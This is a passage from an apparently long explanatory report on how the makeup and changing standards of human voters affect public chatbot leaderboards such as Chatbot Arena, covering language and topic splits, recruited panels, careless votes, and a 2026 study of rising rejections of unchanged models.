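It is also debatable whether the whole advantage is a bias. A model may do well because the earlier answers follow conventions it was trained on, which is weak evidence of its general quality. But a programmer who chose Claude may have done so because its answers suit the work, and would then prefer another Claude model for the same reason. The regression can't separate the two cases. Removing the advantage makes sense for a ranking meant to describe how models do in any conversation, but someone choosing a model for this programmer would want to keep part of it.

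#### Prompts and buttons without a correction

The two terms do not adjust for the different prompts in direct chat. Suppose a model good at coding leads a rival by 10 points in ordinary battles and by 60 in direct chats. As the share of direct-chat votes rises from zero to half, its pooled lead rises from 10 points to about 35. Arena's weights for how often each pair of models meets don't prevent this, because they don't depend on whether a battle took place in direct chat.

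The voting options also differ. In a direct chat, visitors either pick a winner or skip, and Arena discards the skipped battles, so every vote picks a winner. Ordinary battles also include ties and "both are bad" votes, which pull the two models' scores together. In the earlier example of stricter voters, A won 48 battles, B won 24, and 28 ended in "both are bad", which gave A a lead of 85 points. If the same people had skipped those 28 battles in a direct chat, A would have won two thirds of the remaining 72, and its lead would have been 120 points. The extra 35 points come entirely from the way of voting, because the people, answers and preferences are the same.

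Any measure of how strictly people judge has to exclude direct-chat votes. If "both are bad" made up 20% of ordinary votes and direct chats came to supply half of all votes, the overall share would fall to 10%, and people would seem to have become twice as easy to please.

Arena's rivals have made similar choices. On Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, users can also skip a comparison that appears during a chat. Scale Labs, the company's research group, took its users' job titles from their résumés, so it can at least check whether people in different professions use chatbots differently. Arena continues to add sources of votes. It introduced an agent mode for longer tasks in June 2026, and Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that battles between images began appearing there on 21 October. Five days later, these battles began counting towards the image leaderboard, with a filter that shows them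 separately. A similar filter for direct chats on the text leaderboard would show readers how much the ranking depends on them.

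## How far the order of models depends on who votes

Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B in 70% of battles, while other users prefer A in only 40%. If programmers cast 30% of the votes, A wins 49% of all battles (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%) and trails B by about 7 rating points. If they cast 60% of the votes, A wins 58% and leads by about 56 rating points, even though the models and each group's preferences are the same.

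A takes the lead once programmers cast more than a third of the votes, which is possible only because the two groups prefer different models. If other users also preferred A, say in 60% of battles, A would lead by 92 points in the first case and 115 in the second, and no mix of the two groups could put B ahead. Arena's new users can therefore change the order of two models only if some groups of voters disagree about which is better.

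Arena doesn't publish its voters' jobs or ages. To find out whether groups disagree, researchers have split its votes by language and topic, or recruited people whose backgrounds they know.

### Voters in different languages

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from LMArena's July 2025 data release, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to every language, language family, kind of task and combination of these that had at least 50 votes. Splitting the votes by language changed the results a great deal, while splitting them by task alone changed them very little. In the rankings for single language families, the five models ranked highest overall moved an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4, third overall, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes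 Arabic and Hausa.

Much of this variation could be due to chance. In a group of 50 votes, each of the 52 models takes part in about two battles on average, and a model that wins both gets an extreme score. In Italian creative writing, for example, voters preferred an experimental Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an Amazon model. No battle linked the first two models to the other two, but the fitted ranking still ordered all four. The team also tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are. Task groups are much larger, which may be why their rankings stayed closer to the overall one.

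Two of the paper's most striking figures are weak evidence of disagreement between groups of voters. One is that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because a vote for A over B offsets a vote for B over A. If A is rated 100 points above B, it should win about 64 of every 100 decisive votes. B's 36 votes then cancel 36 of A's, so 72 of the 100 cancel even if every group of voters has the same tastes.

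Five rankings together also "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gave the winner a high enough probability. Five randomly ordered rankings would cover about as many if they assigned high enough probabilities to their predicted winners, since each would be right about half the time and all five would be wrong on only 0.5⁵, or 3%, of votes. One set the team selected came from Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic coding and Romanian specialist-knowledge prompts. It includes no English group, although English is by far the most common language on the site.

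*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) provides better evidence that the differences between languages are real. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues first calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would prefer different models. For the five most contested pairs of models, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did much better against a reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 in other languages than in English, although the Claude model was stronger overall. These five pairs are the most extreme of more than a thousand, though, and two equally good models could come close to 50% by chance.

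The team then looked for the mix of models that would do best in its weakest language group. A mix could, for example, send half of the users to one model and half to another. Based on all votes together, the best choice was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. To do well in every language group, the mix also needed DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The team had set aside a fifth of the votes for testing, and on those votes, mixes chosen this way did better in the weakest group. Chance differences usually disappear in new votes, so at least some of the differences between languages are probably real.

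Groups of voters may also rank models differently for reasons other than taste. A model may write worse Russian than English, for example, in which case a Russian speaker and an English speaker with identical standards would rank it differently. This affects the leaderboard in the same way as a difference in taste.

### Voters with different questions

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from the same data release into 53 topics. Software development made up about 30% of the prompts. The researchers calculated the correlation between the ranking in each topic and the overall ranking, with 1 meaning the same order.

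| Topic | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | Over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. According to a language model's analysis of the winning answers, Claude succeeded because it was precise with structured data. MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese company, was 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

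These results seem to contradict Moondra and colleagues' finding that tasks hardly matter. The findings probably differ because that study used Arena's ten broad labels, such as "complexity" and "real world", and one prompt can have several. A ranking for "complexity" averages over many subjects, so it can't show that a model is good at databases and poor at web pages.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose topics, weight each one and see the resulting ranking. A company that mostly processes data and gave that topic most of the weight would see several Claude models near the top. On Arena, the weights depend on who visits, so Claude would probably rise if accountants asking for help with spreadsheets replaced some of the software developers.

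### Factions that a single ranking can't show

Even a complete set of pairwise results can fail to show how divided the voters are. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, so a user from the minority who tries the top three finds only the models they like least. In a second population, opinions are spread out, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every pair of models gets the same result in both populations, so Arena would publish the same ranking and scores even if its voters changed from the second population to the first.

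The team measures this problem with a condition called local stability. A top three fails if more than a third of users prefer the same excluded model to all three, a top four fails if more than a quarter prefer the same excluded model to all four, and so on. In the divided population, the top three is a, b and c, and it fails because 40% of users prefer f to all of them.

The team also ran a simulation with 20 leading models. They took the models' rankings in the 20 largest prompt categories in Arena's data and created imaginary users whose preferences each varied around one of those rankings. When users in the same category had very similar preferences, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed. With more variety within categories, only the top five failed, and with a great deal of variety, every list passed. Each imaginary user followed a single category, whereas a real visitor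 may ask about several. The simulation shows that Arena's ranking could leave out a large group, but not that it has done so.

### Panels whose members are known

Scale AI, a company that sells human data, knows much more about the voters on its SEAL Showdown leaderboard. It admits only verified users and allows each person one account. These voters are not a cross-section of the public. In September 2025 their median age was 31, 88.6% had a college degree, and 7.4% were 55 or older. About a third lived in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Coding accounted for 12.4% of their prompts, far less than on Arena. Scale AI describes them as casual users because about 60% had voted in three or fewer battles.

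Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE that comes closer to one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then picked a winner or a tie. The team extended the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustment for each group:

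A's advantage = strength of A − strength of B + (group adjustment for A − group adjustment for B)

A participant's adjustment combines the effects of their age, ethnicity and politics. The final ranking weights these groups by their share of the population in census data.

People's preferences among models differed most by age. The table shows how far, on average, a model's rank in one group was from its overall rank among 28 models.

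| Trait | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from Mistral AI, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or older. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from every group, so age probably doesn't stand out merely because its groups were smaller. But participants chose their topics, and older people may have asked about different things, so the study can't show whether the age groups differed in their tastes or in their questions. It also didn't test gender or education.

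Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% in the youngest group. This difference has little effect on scores. If one model wins 60% of the decisive votes against another, the additional ties reduce its lead from about 63 points to 61.

First place depended much less on who voted. The statistical model estimated a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older participants in both countries. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports a similar pattern going into 2026. By then Gemini 3 Pro led, age was still the largest source of disagreement, and the top models did consistently well across groups while others varied a lot.

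Versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first on the other two sites when nobody adjusted the votes for style.

| | Arena | Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anonymous visitors | Verified users, mostly young graduates | Paid participants in the US and UK |
| Programming or technical help | About 30% of prompts | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| First place without style adjustment | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

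The sites classify prompts differently and didn't compare the same models, but the agreement is still impressive for such different groups of people. Gemini lost first place on Showdown because Scale AI chose to adjust for length, formatting and loading time, which dropped Gemini to fourth and put GPT-5 Chat first.

Other models changed places more. OpenAI's o3 was fourth in the ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted to Arena's votes, far above every Claude model, but on Showdown it ranked below all six Claude entries. Showdown's voters may have had different tastes or asked different questions, but differences between leaderboards can also come from their software. Scale AI found that o3's answers often lacked Markdown formatting, and adjusting for formatting alone raised it from ninth place to fifth.

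Prolific and Scale AI both earn money from supplying human participants or their judgments, so they have an interest in showing that it matters who votes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a research collection, could help to settle the question because it links every rating to an anonymised participant and a detailed profile. Its 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations, an average of more than five each, so researchers can check whether a person's preferences stay the same from one conversation to the next. Participants came from 75 countries and, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US that matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. However, the project deliberately sought out controversial and value-laden topics, so its participants probably disagreed more than people do about everyday questions.

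### Careless votes

Some voters hardly look at the answers. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in Arena's data that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies were often almost the same, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% of battles overall.

Voters also often make mistakes when the answers differ in substance. The team had two language models check the answers to maths problems with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 cases in which the checkers agreed. When one chatbot was right and the other wrong, voters chose the correct answer 74% of the time. They tended to make mistakes on calculations that need precision, such as taxes and discounts.

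*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much careless voting could matter by replacing some of the votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones. The dataset had about 55,000 votes on 64 models, and the study followed three of those models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
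| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places, one up and the other down. Llama 2 13B first fell and then rose as the number of random votes grew. One would expect this if its neighbours had almost the same score, because random votes don't favour any model. All three models were outside the top 20, and together they appeared in less than 10% of the battles.

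Like careless clicks on the left-hand answer, random votes shrink the gaps between models' scores. If 10% of votes are random, a 400-point lead shrinks to about 327 points and a 100-point lead to about 90. More careless voting would therefore make the progress from old models to new ones look smaller, but models that are far apart would stay in the same order. Zhao and colleagues knew of no study that estimated how many of Arena's votes were careless.

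Such votes are hard to remove because careful people also disagree. The same team asked four computer-science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, but their agreement on any one criterion never exceeded 27 and was sometimes below 0, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. Deliberate manipulation is a further risk because votes cast to promote a particular model all push the ranking in the same direction.

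### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) from Chatbot Arena data moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a lower-ranked model, once to Vicuna-13B (43rd) and once to StripedHyena (45th). Removing three votes was enough to swap the fifth and sixth models.

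Removing two votes at random would almost never change which version of GPT-4 ranked first, but removing two particular votes did, which shows how small the gap was. Two visitors who had unusual tastes or clicked the wrong button could have decided the top spot. More votes don't help much if the models are nearly equal. In a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing only 17 changed the top team.

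MT-bench, the 80-question test with expert raters, was much more stable. Changing the winner from GPT-4 to Claude v1 required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think this is likely due to the experts and the carefully chosen questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, so their scores could be further apart, and the team found that pairs with closer scores were generally easier to reverse.

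### How large a lead has to be

The opening example gives a rule for how much the voters would have to change to reverse the order of two models. Replacing 10% of the voters can change A's share of wins against B by at most 10 percentage points, even if everyone who leaves always voted for A and everyone who arrives always votes for B. If the voters who leave and those who arrive differ by 30 points, as the programmers and other users did, the same replacement changes A's share by only 3 points. The table shows how many voters would have to be replaced to erase a lead.

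| A's lead in points | A's share of wins | If the groups disagree completely | If they differ by 30 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 50 | 57.1% | 7.1% | 24% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 26.0% | 87% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 40.9% | Impossible |

The same calculation works for the language of prompts. The share of Chatbot Arena prompts in English fell early on by about 20 percentage points. If A's share of wins were 30 percentage points higher in English than in other languages, this fall would erase a lead of about 42 rating points. For most pairs of models, the share of wins probably differs less between languages, so the effect would be smaller.

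According to Moondra and colleagues, only 50 points separated the first 50 models on Arena in May 2026, an average of about one point per place. The paper gives the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but a 50-point lead on Arena's scale means 57%. If two groups of voters differ by 30 percentage points in how often they prefer one model to its neighbour, replacing 0.5% of the voters with people from the other group could reverse a one-point lead. A model could move ten places or more without a large change in its score, so a rise from 19th to 9th may mean only that the mix of voters changed slightly that month.

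A lead of 200 points is much safer, because the order would change only if people with clearly different preferences replaced almost nine in ten voters. Arena's community has grown enough since 2025 for a turnover of that size, but neither the language data nor the panels suggest that newcomers disagree that strongly with earlier users about models this far apart.

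## The November 2026 study of voters judging unchanged models

A model's results can also change when the same people keep voting but come to expect more from chatbots. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published a direct test of this drift in standards. They measured how often visitors to Chatbot Arena rejected both answers from pairs of unchanged models in 2023 and in 2024. The visitors didn't know which models they were judging.

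### One constant for each pair

The team used the log of 1.8 million battles that LMSYS released in August 2024, starting from 1 May 2023, two days after the "both are bad" button appeared. Of the 129 models in the log, they treated 106 as frozen. These were 33 dated versions, such as the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and 73 models with published weights, such as Llama 2 70B. They left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model, including Google's gemini-pro and LMSYS's own Vicuna, which LMSYS had upgraded during this period. The frozen models formed 2,231 pairs with 1,260,967 votes, or 70% of the total.

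Counting rejections each month would not reveal standard drift, because the site kept changing which pairs people saw. Suppose visitors reject both answers in 30% of battles between two weak models and in 10% of battles between two strong ones, and the weak pair makes up 80% of battles. The overall rejection share is 26%. Five months later, the two shares have risen to 35% and 15%, but the weak pair makes up only 20% of battles. The overall share has fallen to 19%, although visitors have become harsher on both pairs.

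Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each pair its own constant in a linear regression:

chance of "both are bad" = constant for the pair + β × months since 1 May 2023

Each pair's constant covers everything about its two models that stays the same, including how good they are, so the constants account for the lasting difference between the weak pair and the strong one. The coefficient β then measures only how the share changes within pairs, which in the example is one percentage point a month. It can only reflect a change in the voters, their prompts or the platform. The platform includes how the site runs the models, so the team had to check that separately.

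### More rejections of the same models

The table shows how votes on the same pair changed per month, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Average share | May 2023 to August 2024 | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the increase in rejections was matched by a fall in decisive votes. LMSYS had originally offered both "tie" and "both are bad" to visitors who were unsure, so some rejections may only mean that the voter couldn't decide. But ties didn't increase, as they should have if visitors had merely become less decisive.

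A news story or a busy week can affect the votes on every pair at once, so a million votes provide less certainty than a million independent votes would. Allowing for such weekly shocks more than doubled the standard error of the main estimate, from 0.07 to 0.18. The 95% confidence interval is still above zero, running from about 1.4 to 2.1 points a month.

Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, so their results can be compared without a regression. The rejection share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The pairs included the June 2023 version of GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, both among the strongest models of 2023, as well as pairs of small open models. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

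Few pairs have such a long record. Of the votes on frozen pairs, 92% date from 2024, and half are for pairs that visitors judged over about two months or less. By August 2024 the estimated rejection share for the same pair was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level. Chen and colleagues pieced this figure together from many short, overlapping records, much as Arena links retired models to current ones through shared opponents. Among the pairs with at least six months of votes, mostly open models from 2023, the rise was only 1.10 points a month. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its size over the whole period.

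### The preference for the stronger model

To test whether harsher voters still pick the same winners, the team looked at decisive votes between models at least 20 rating points apart. The stronger model's share of these votes showed no trend in 2024. The confidence interval allows for a change of up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction between January and August, or about 15 Arena points for an average pair. Rejections rose by about 14 percentage points over the same months. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), a Polish newspaper report on the study, wrongly said that users had stopped telling better answers from worse ones.

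The record for 2023 is less reassuring, because the stronger model's share fell in the first months to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. It then partly recovered, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. A straight line fitted to these decisive votes over the whole period still slopes slightly upward, because 91% of them date from 2024 and largely determine the slope.

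A fall of 5 percentage points matters. If the stronger model's share in a typical pair went from 71.7% to 66.7%, its lead shrank from about 160 Arena points to about 120. The early figures come from few votes on a small set of models, so the true fall may have been smaller or larger. But anyone comparing 2023 with 2026 has to rely on those early votes. The evidence for stable relative judgments covers about seven months of 2024 and doesn't extend back to the site's opening.

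Even the flat result for 2024 could hide changes. The figure pools all pairs, so gains for the stronger model in some pairs could cancel losses in others. Rejections also affect which battles produce a winner. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of 50 decisive votes on easy prompts and 60% of 50 on hard ones, or 65% overall. If visitors then reject both answers in half of the battles on hard prompts, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes rises to 66.7%, although nobody's preference has changed. A slight decline in people's preference for the stronger model could offset that rise and leave the share flat.

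### Better models, about as many rejections

While visitors became harsher towards pairs of unchanged models, the models on the site improved greatly. The average rating of the models in each month's battles rose by 245 points from May 2023 to August 2024. A model drawn from the last month's battles would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first month, counting ties as half a win. Despite this improvement, the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles rose slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

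Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, with better models and rising standards cancelling each other out. How well the comparison fits depends on the end date. The monthly share varied between 13.8% and 20.6%. It was highest in August 2024, but the log covers only the first half of that month.

Those two weeks were also unusual. On 7 August the number of battles rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 a day, and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points. Dunlap and colleagues found a wave of "strawberry" questions in the same week. Someone who sees two chatbots fail this riddle has a good reason to press "both are bad", so the jump may reflect one popular question more than higher standards. Leaving out that week lowers the main trend from 1.71 to 1.56 points a month, so most of the rise doesn't depend on it.

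### Different voters or stricter ones

The rise on frozen pairs could still come from a change in who was voting, with sceptics gradually replacing enthusiasts. The log contains a scrambled version of each voter's IP address, so the team could compare votes from the same address.

| Comparison | Votes | Change in rejections per month |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 1,260,967 | +1.71 |
| Same address over at least a month | 365,074 | +1.90 |
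| Same address and same pair, at least a month apart | 11,642 | +2.30 |
| First recorded vote, by date of arrival | 344,524 | +1.25 |

The +1.90 estimate comes from a regression with a separate constant for each address and each pair. An address that always rejects 30% of answers therefore adds nothing to the trend, however late it appears in the log. The estimate would have been about zero if the rise had come only from voters who reject more answers replacing voters who reject fewer, but it was slightly higher than the estimate for all voters.

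Separate constants for addresses and pairs don't account for any particular dislike a voter may have for one pair. Suppose a Russian speaker is especially hard on two small models that write poor Russian. If the site happened to show them this pair mostly in the later months, they would seem to have become stricter. The test that produced +2.30 avoids this problem by comparing votes from the same address on the same two models. It uses less than 1% of the votes, from 1,292 addresses, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1.0 to 3.6.

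Practice could also make people stricter, because frequent voters learn what to look for. In the same calendar month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to be rejections than other votes. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier votes, the trend for the same address fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month. Practice may therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

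The test of first votes removes the effect of practice on the site by comparing how people who first voted in, say, June 2023 and people who first voted in June 2024 judged the same pair. The later group was harsher, and the site can't have taught them to be strict, because they were voting for the first time. However, this test doesn't rule out a composition change, since people who discovered the site in 2024 may have been more critical to begin with. Some may not have been newcomers, because a regular voter with a new address also counts as a first-time voter.

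The same-address tests are also imperfect because the person using an address can change, and a change in who votes would then look like the same voters changing their standards. Large shared addresses should be among the most active, though, and leaving out the most active 1% barely changed the trend (+1.83). More broadly, only 6% of addresses, which cast 29% of the votes, appeared over at least a month, and the log can't show whether the people behind the other 94% became stricter.

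#### A fifth of the votes from 1% of addresses

The most active 1% of addresses, some 4,000 to 5,000 of them, cast 22% of all votes on frozen pairs, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each, compared with an average of 2.5 for the rest. These addresses don't explain the rise in rejections, since the overall trend is still 1.65 points a month when they are excluded.

The most active voters could matter more for the ranking. If voters at the most active addresses chose model A over model B 80% of the time and other voters split evenly, A would win 56.6% of all votes and lead by about 46 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether active voters prefer different models, so it's unknown whether anything like this happened.

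### Harder prompts, altered models and a changing page

The answers might have looked worse for reasons other than a change in the voters. To test this, the team repeated the main regression on many subsets of the votes and with various adjustments. The trend was positive in all 28 versions, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. The table shows the checks most relevant to the other explanations.

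| Check | Change in rejections per month |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for prompt language, code, maths and difficulty | +1.63 |
| English prompts only | +1.53 |
| Easy English prompts, single question | +1.30 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | +1.41 |
| Two open-weight models | +2.12 |
| Two models with stable answer length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between major page changes | +2.61 |
| Within periods between any page changes | +1.03 |

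#### Prompts

Prompts grew longer during these months, and a smaller share of them were in English. But rejections rose by at least 1.5 points a month in each of the seven most common languages, with the largest rise in Korean, at 3.75 points a month. They also rose on easy prompts, where the task should have changed least.

The log has no text, which weakens these checks. Two programming prompts can have the same difficulty tags even if one is for a short function and the other is for a repair to a large program. All the recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only 2% of the variation in votes.

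Chen and colleagues used a method from the economist Emily Oster to estimate how much the unrecorded features could affect the trend. Adding the recorded features explained another 1.9% of the variation and lowered the trend by 0.14 points, from 1.71 to 1.57. If the unrecorded features explained a further 8% and lowered the trend at the same rate, it would fall by about another 0.59 points (0.14 × 8 / 1.9), to 0.98. To bring the trend to zero, they would have to explain a further 21%, about eleven times as much as the recorded features added.

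That seems unlikely, since much of the variation in single votes comes from people's tastes and chance. But the rate is an assumption that nobody can check without the text. Harder prompts probably account for some of the rise, but they could account for all of it only if the hidden change were improbably large.

The most convincing check would be to follow identical prompts over time. The log flags prompts that recur often, and the trend on these was 1.61 points a month, but the confidence interval includes zero. The flag also doesn't identify the prompts, so the frequent prompts of 2024 may have been different from those of 2023.

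#### The service behind the models

Even when a model's weights are published, people may not get the same answers from it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the output of commercial services for four Llama models with that of Meta's published weights. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services tested gave a different distribution of answers than Meta's weights did. A provider may, for example, compress a model to save money without telling its customers. The study didn't test Chatbot Arena, but it covers the same period and the same kind of model.

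Chen and colleagues looked for such changes in the length of the answers. After adjusting for the opponent and for the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English, they found that only 8 of 40 models had a stable answer length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month, while those of GPT-4 Turbo's January 2024 preview shrank by 4.0%. A change in visitors' questions would probably have pushed both models in the same direction, so the service behind at least some "frozen" models likely changed.

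For pairs of models with stable answer lengths, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the main estimate. Changes in how the models were served may explain part of the difference, although these pairs also come from different months. Such changes are unlikely to explain the whole trend, because companies and hosts would all have had to make their models worse at about the same pace. Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in rejections, and the rise on other models' pairs predicted most of it.

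A steady answer length also doesn't prove that nothing else changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in spring 2026, users of its coding tool were right to complain. The company had reduced the tool's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that made it discard its earlier reasoning, and later instructed it to write less. Developers who used the models directly were not affected. An answer-length check would probably have caught the instruction to write less, but it could have missed the bug. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Rising standards among users would make a real decline even harder to spot.

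#### The voting page

The public code for the battle page changed 56 times during the study, and 11 of the changes affected at least 50 lines. If a new layout had made the "both are bad" button easier to find, rejections would have jumped once and then levelled off. A straight line fitted to the whole period would slope upwards even if voters' standards had not changed.

The team therefore gave each period between changes its own constant, so that only a rise within periods counted. The estimated rise was 2.61 points a month when they divided the time at the 11 major changes and 1.03 when they divided it at all 56. With 56 divisions, most periods last only a few days, which leaves little time to observe a slow drift. The estimate depends heavily on the method, but both figures are clearly above zero.

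The study also measured the jumps at the major changes directly. The average jump, up or down, was 1.6 points, the same as at 36 comparison dates away from any major change. Only two of the jumps were statistically significant, and in both cases rejections fell. The dates of the major changes come from the code, so the live page may have changed a little earlier or later. Even so, the new layouts don't seem to have caused the rise.

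### A reference level that rises with the whole field

Chen and colleagues use adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964, to explain why visitors might have become stricter. According to this theory, people judge a thing against a reference level formed by all the similar things they have experienced. Better chatbots arrived every few months in 2023 and 2024, and many people used several of them. Their reference level would have risen as chatbots improved, so a model that stayed the same would have seemed worse.

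This explanation fits the first votes especially well. First-time voters on the site were stricter in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. It also fits the finding that rejections rose about as fast for the strongest third of pairs as for the weakest. If people had only lost patience with outdated models, rejections should have risen fastest for the weakest pairs.

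But the study has no record of which chatbots each person had used. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by 7.3 percentage points for every 100-point increase in the average rating of the models on the site. That average rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. For example, people may have become more familiar with chatbots' typical mistakes, or the novelty may have worn off.

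The previous battle provides a more direct test of whether seeing a strong model immediately raises people's standards, because the site chooses which models a visitor sees. People were not harsher in the battle after a strong model. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 points stronger, the chance of a rejection changed by −0.11 percentage points (confidence interval −0.29 to 0.07). When the team compared votes from the same address, people were slightly milder after a strong model.

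The authors had predicted no such immediate effect, because a single encounter hardly changes a reference level built up over a long time. The result is compatible with their theory but doesn't support it much, since people would also show no immediate effect if better models had no influence on their standards. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, a rise of 7.3 points would take about a hundred such encounters, and most visitors cast only a few votes. So if the theory is right, nearly all of the adaptation must have happened outside Chatbot Arena.

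The evidence from new releases is also inconclusive. Rejections of pairs of unchanged models rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared on the site in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April.

#### Higher standards or closer reading

A voter can become harder to please by raising their standards or by noticing more mistakes. Someone who accepted an answer with an invented reference in 2023 might reject it in 2024 because they now expect chatbots to do better, or because they have started checking references and noticed the invention for the first time. Chen and colleagues call both kinds of voter "pickier", and the votes don't show which kind a voter is.

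LMSYS's graduate students checked facts and gave GPT-4-Turbo a wider lead than visitors did. If visitors had started checking facts too, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have grown. That share stayed flat in 2024, which slightly favours the explanation that visitors' expectations rose. This evidence is weak because closer reading could also reveal flaws in both answers equally often.

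"Changing Voters on Public Chatbot Leaderboards" proposes an experiment that could test both the theory and this distinction. Some people would use stronger AI and others weaker AI for similar tasks, and then everyone would judge the same saved pairs of answers. Including answers with known flaws would show whether people had raised their standards or were noticing more mistakes.

### Rejections after August 2024

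The study's data end just before the site added reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Arena's Peter Gostev presented later figures in a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). To keep weak models from dominating the results, he counted only battles between the top 25 models.

| Period | Share of "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 17–20% |
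| After OpenAI's o1 | About 12% |
| Latest period, early 2026 | About 9% |

On expert-level software prompts, rejections fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Rejections in mathematics started at 25–27% and dropped sharply, while creative writing improved less.

From late 2024, the best models therefore seem to have started improving faster than people's standards rose. Arena's filters may also explain some of the decline, if Gostev's figures exclude the votes they remove. Since September 2025, the filters have removed image requests sent to models that can't draw.

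A lower rejection share doesn't mean that standard drift stopped. The top 25 models keep changing, so the figures combine improvements in the models with any changes in the voters and their prompts. Gostev thinks that people's expectations continued to shift and that they now ask harder questions, which could explain why rejections rose again at times in some expert fields. If rejections of frozen pairs had continued to rise by 1.71 points a month for another 18 months, they would have risen a further 31 points. Researchers would need votes on frozen pairs from 2025 and 2026 to find out whether this happened.

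## Whether rankings from different years measure the same thing

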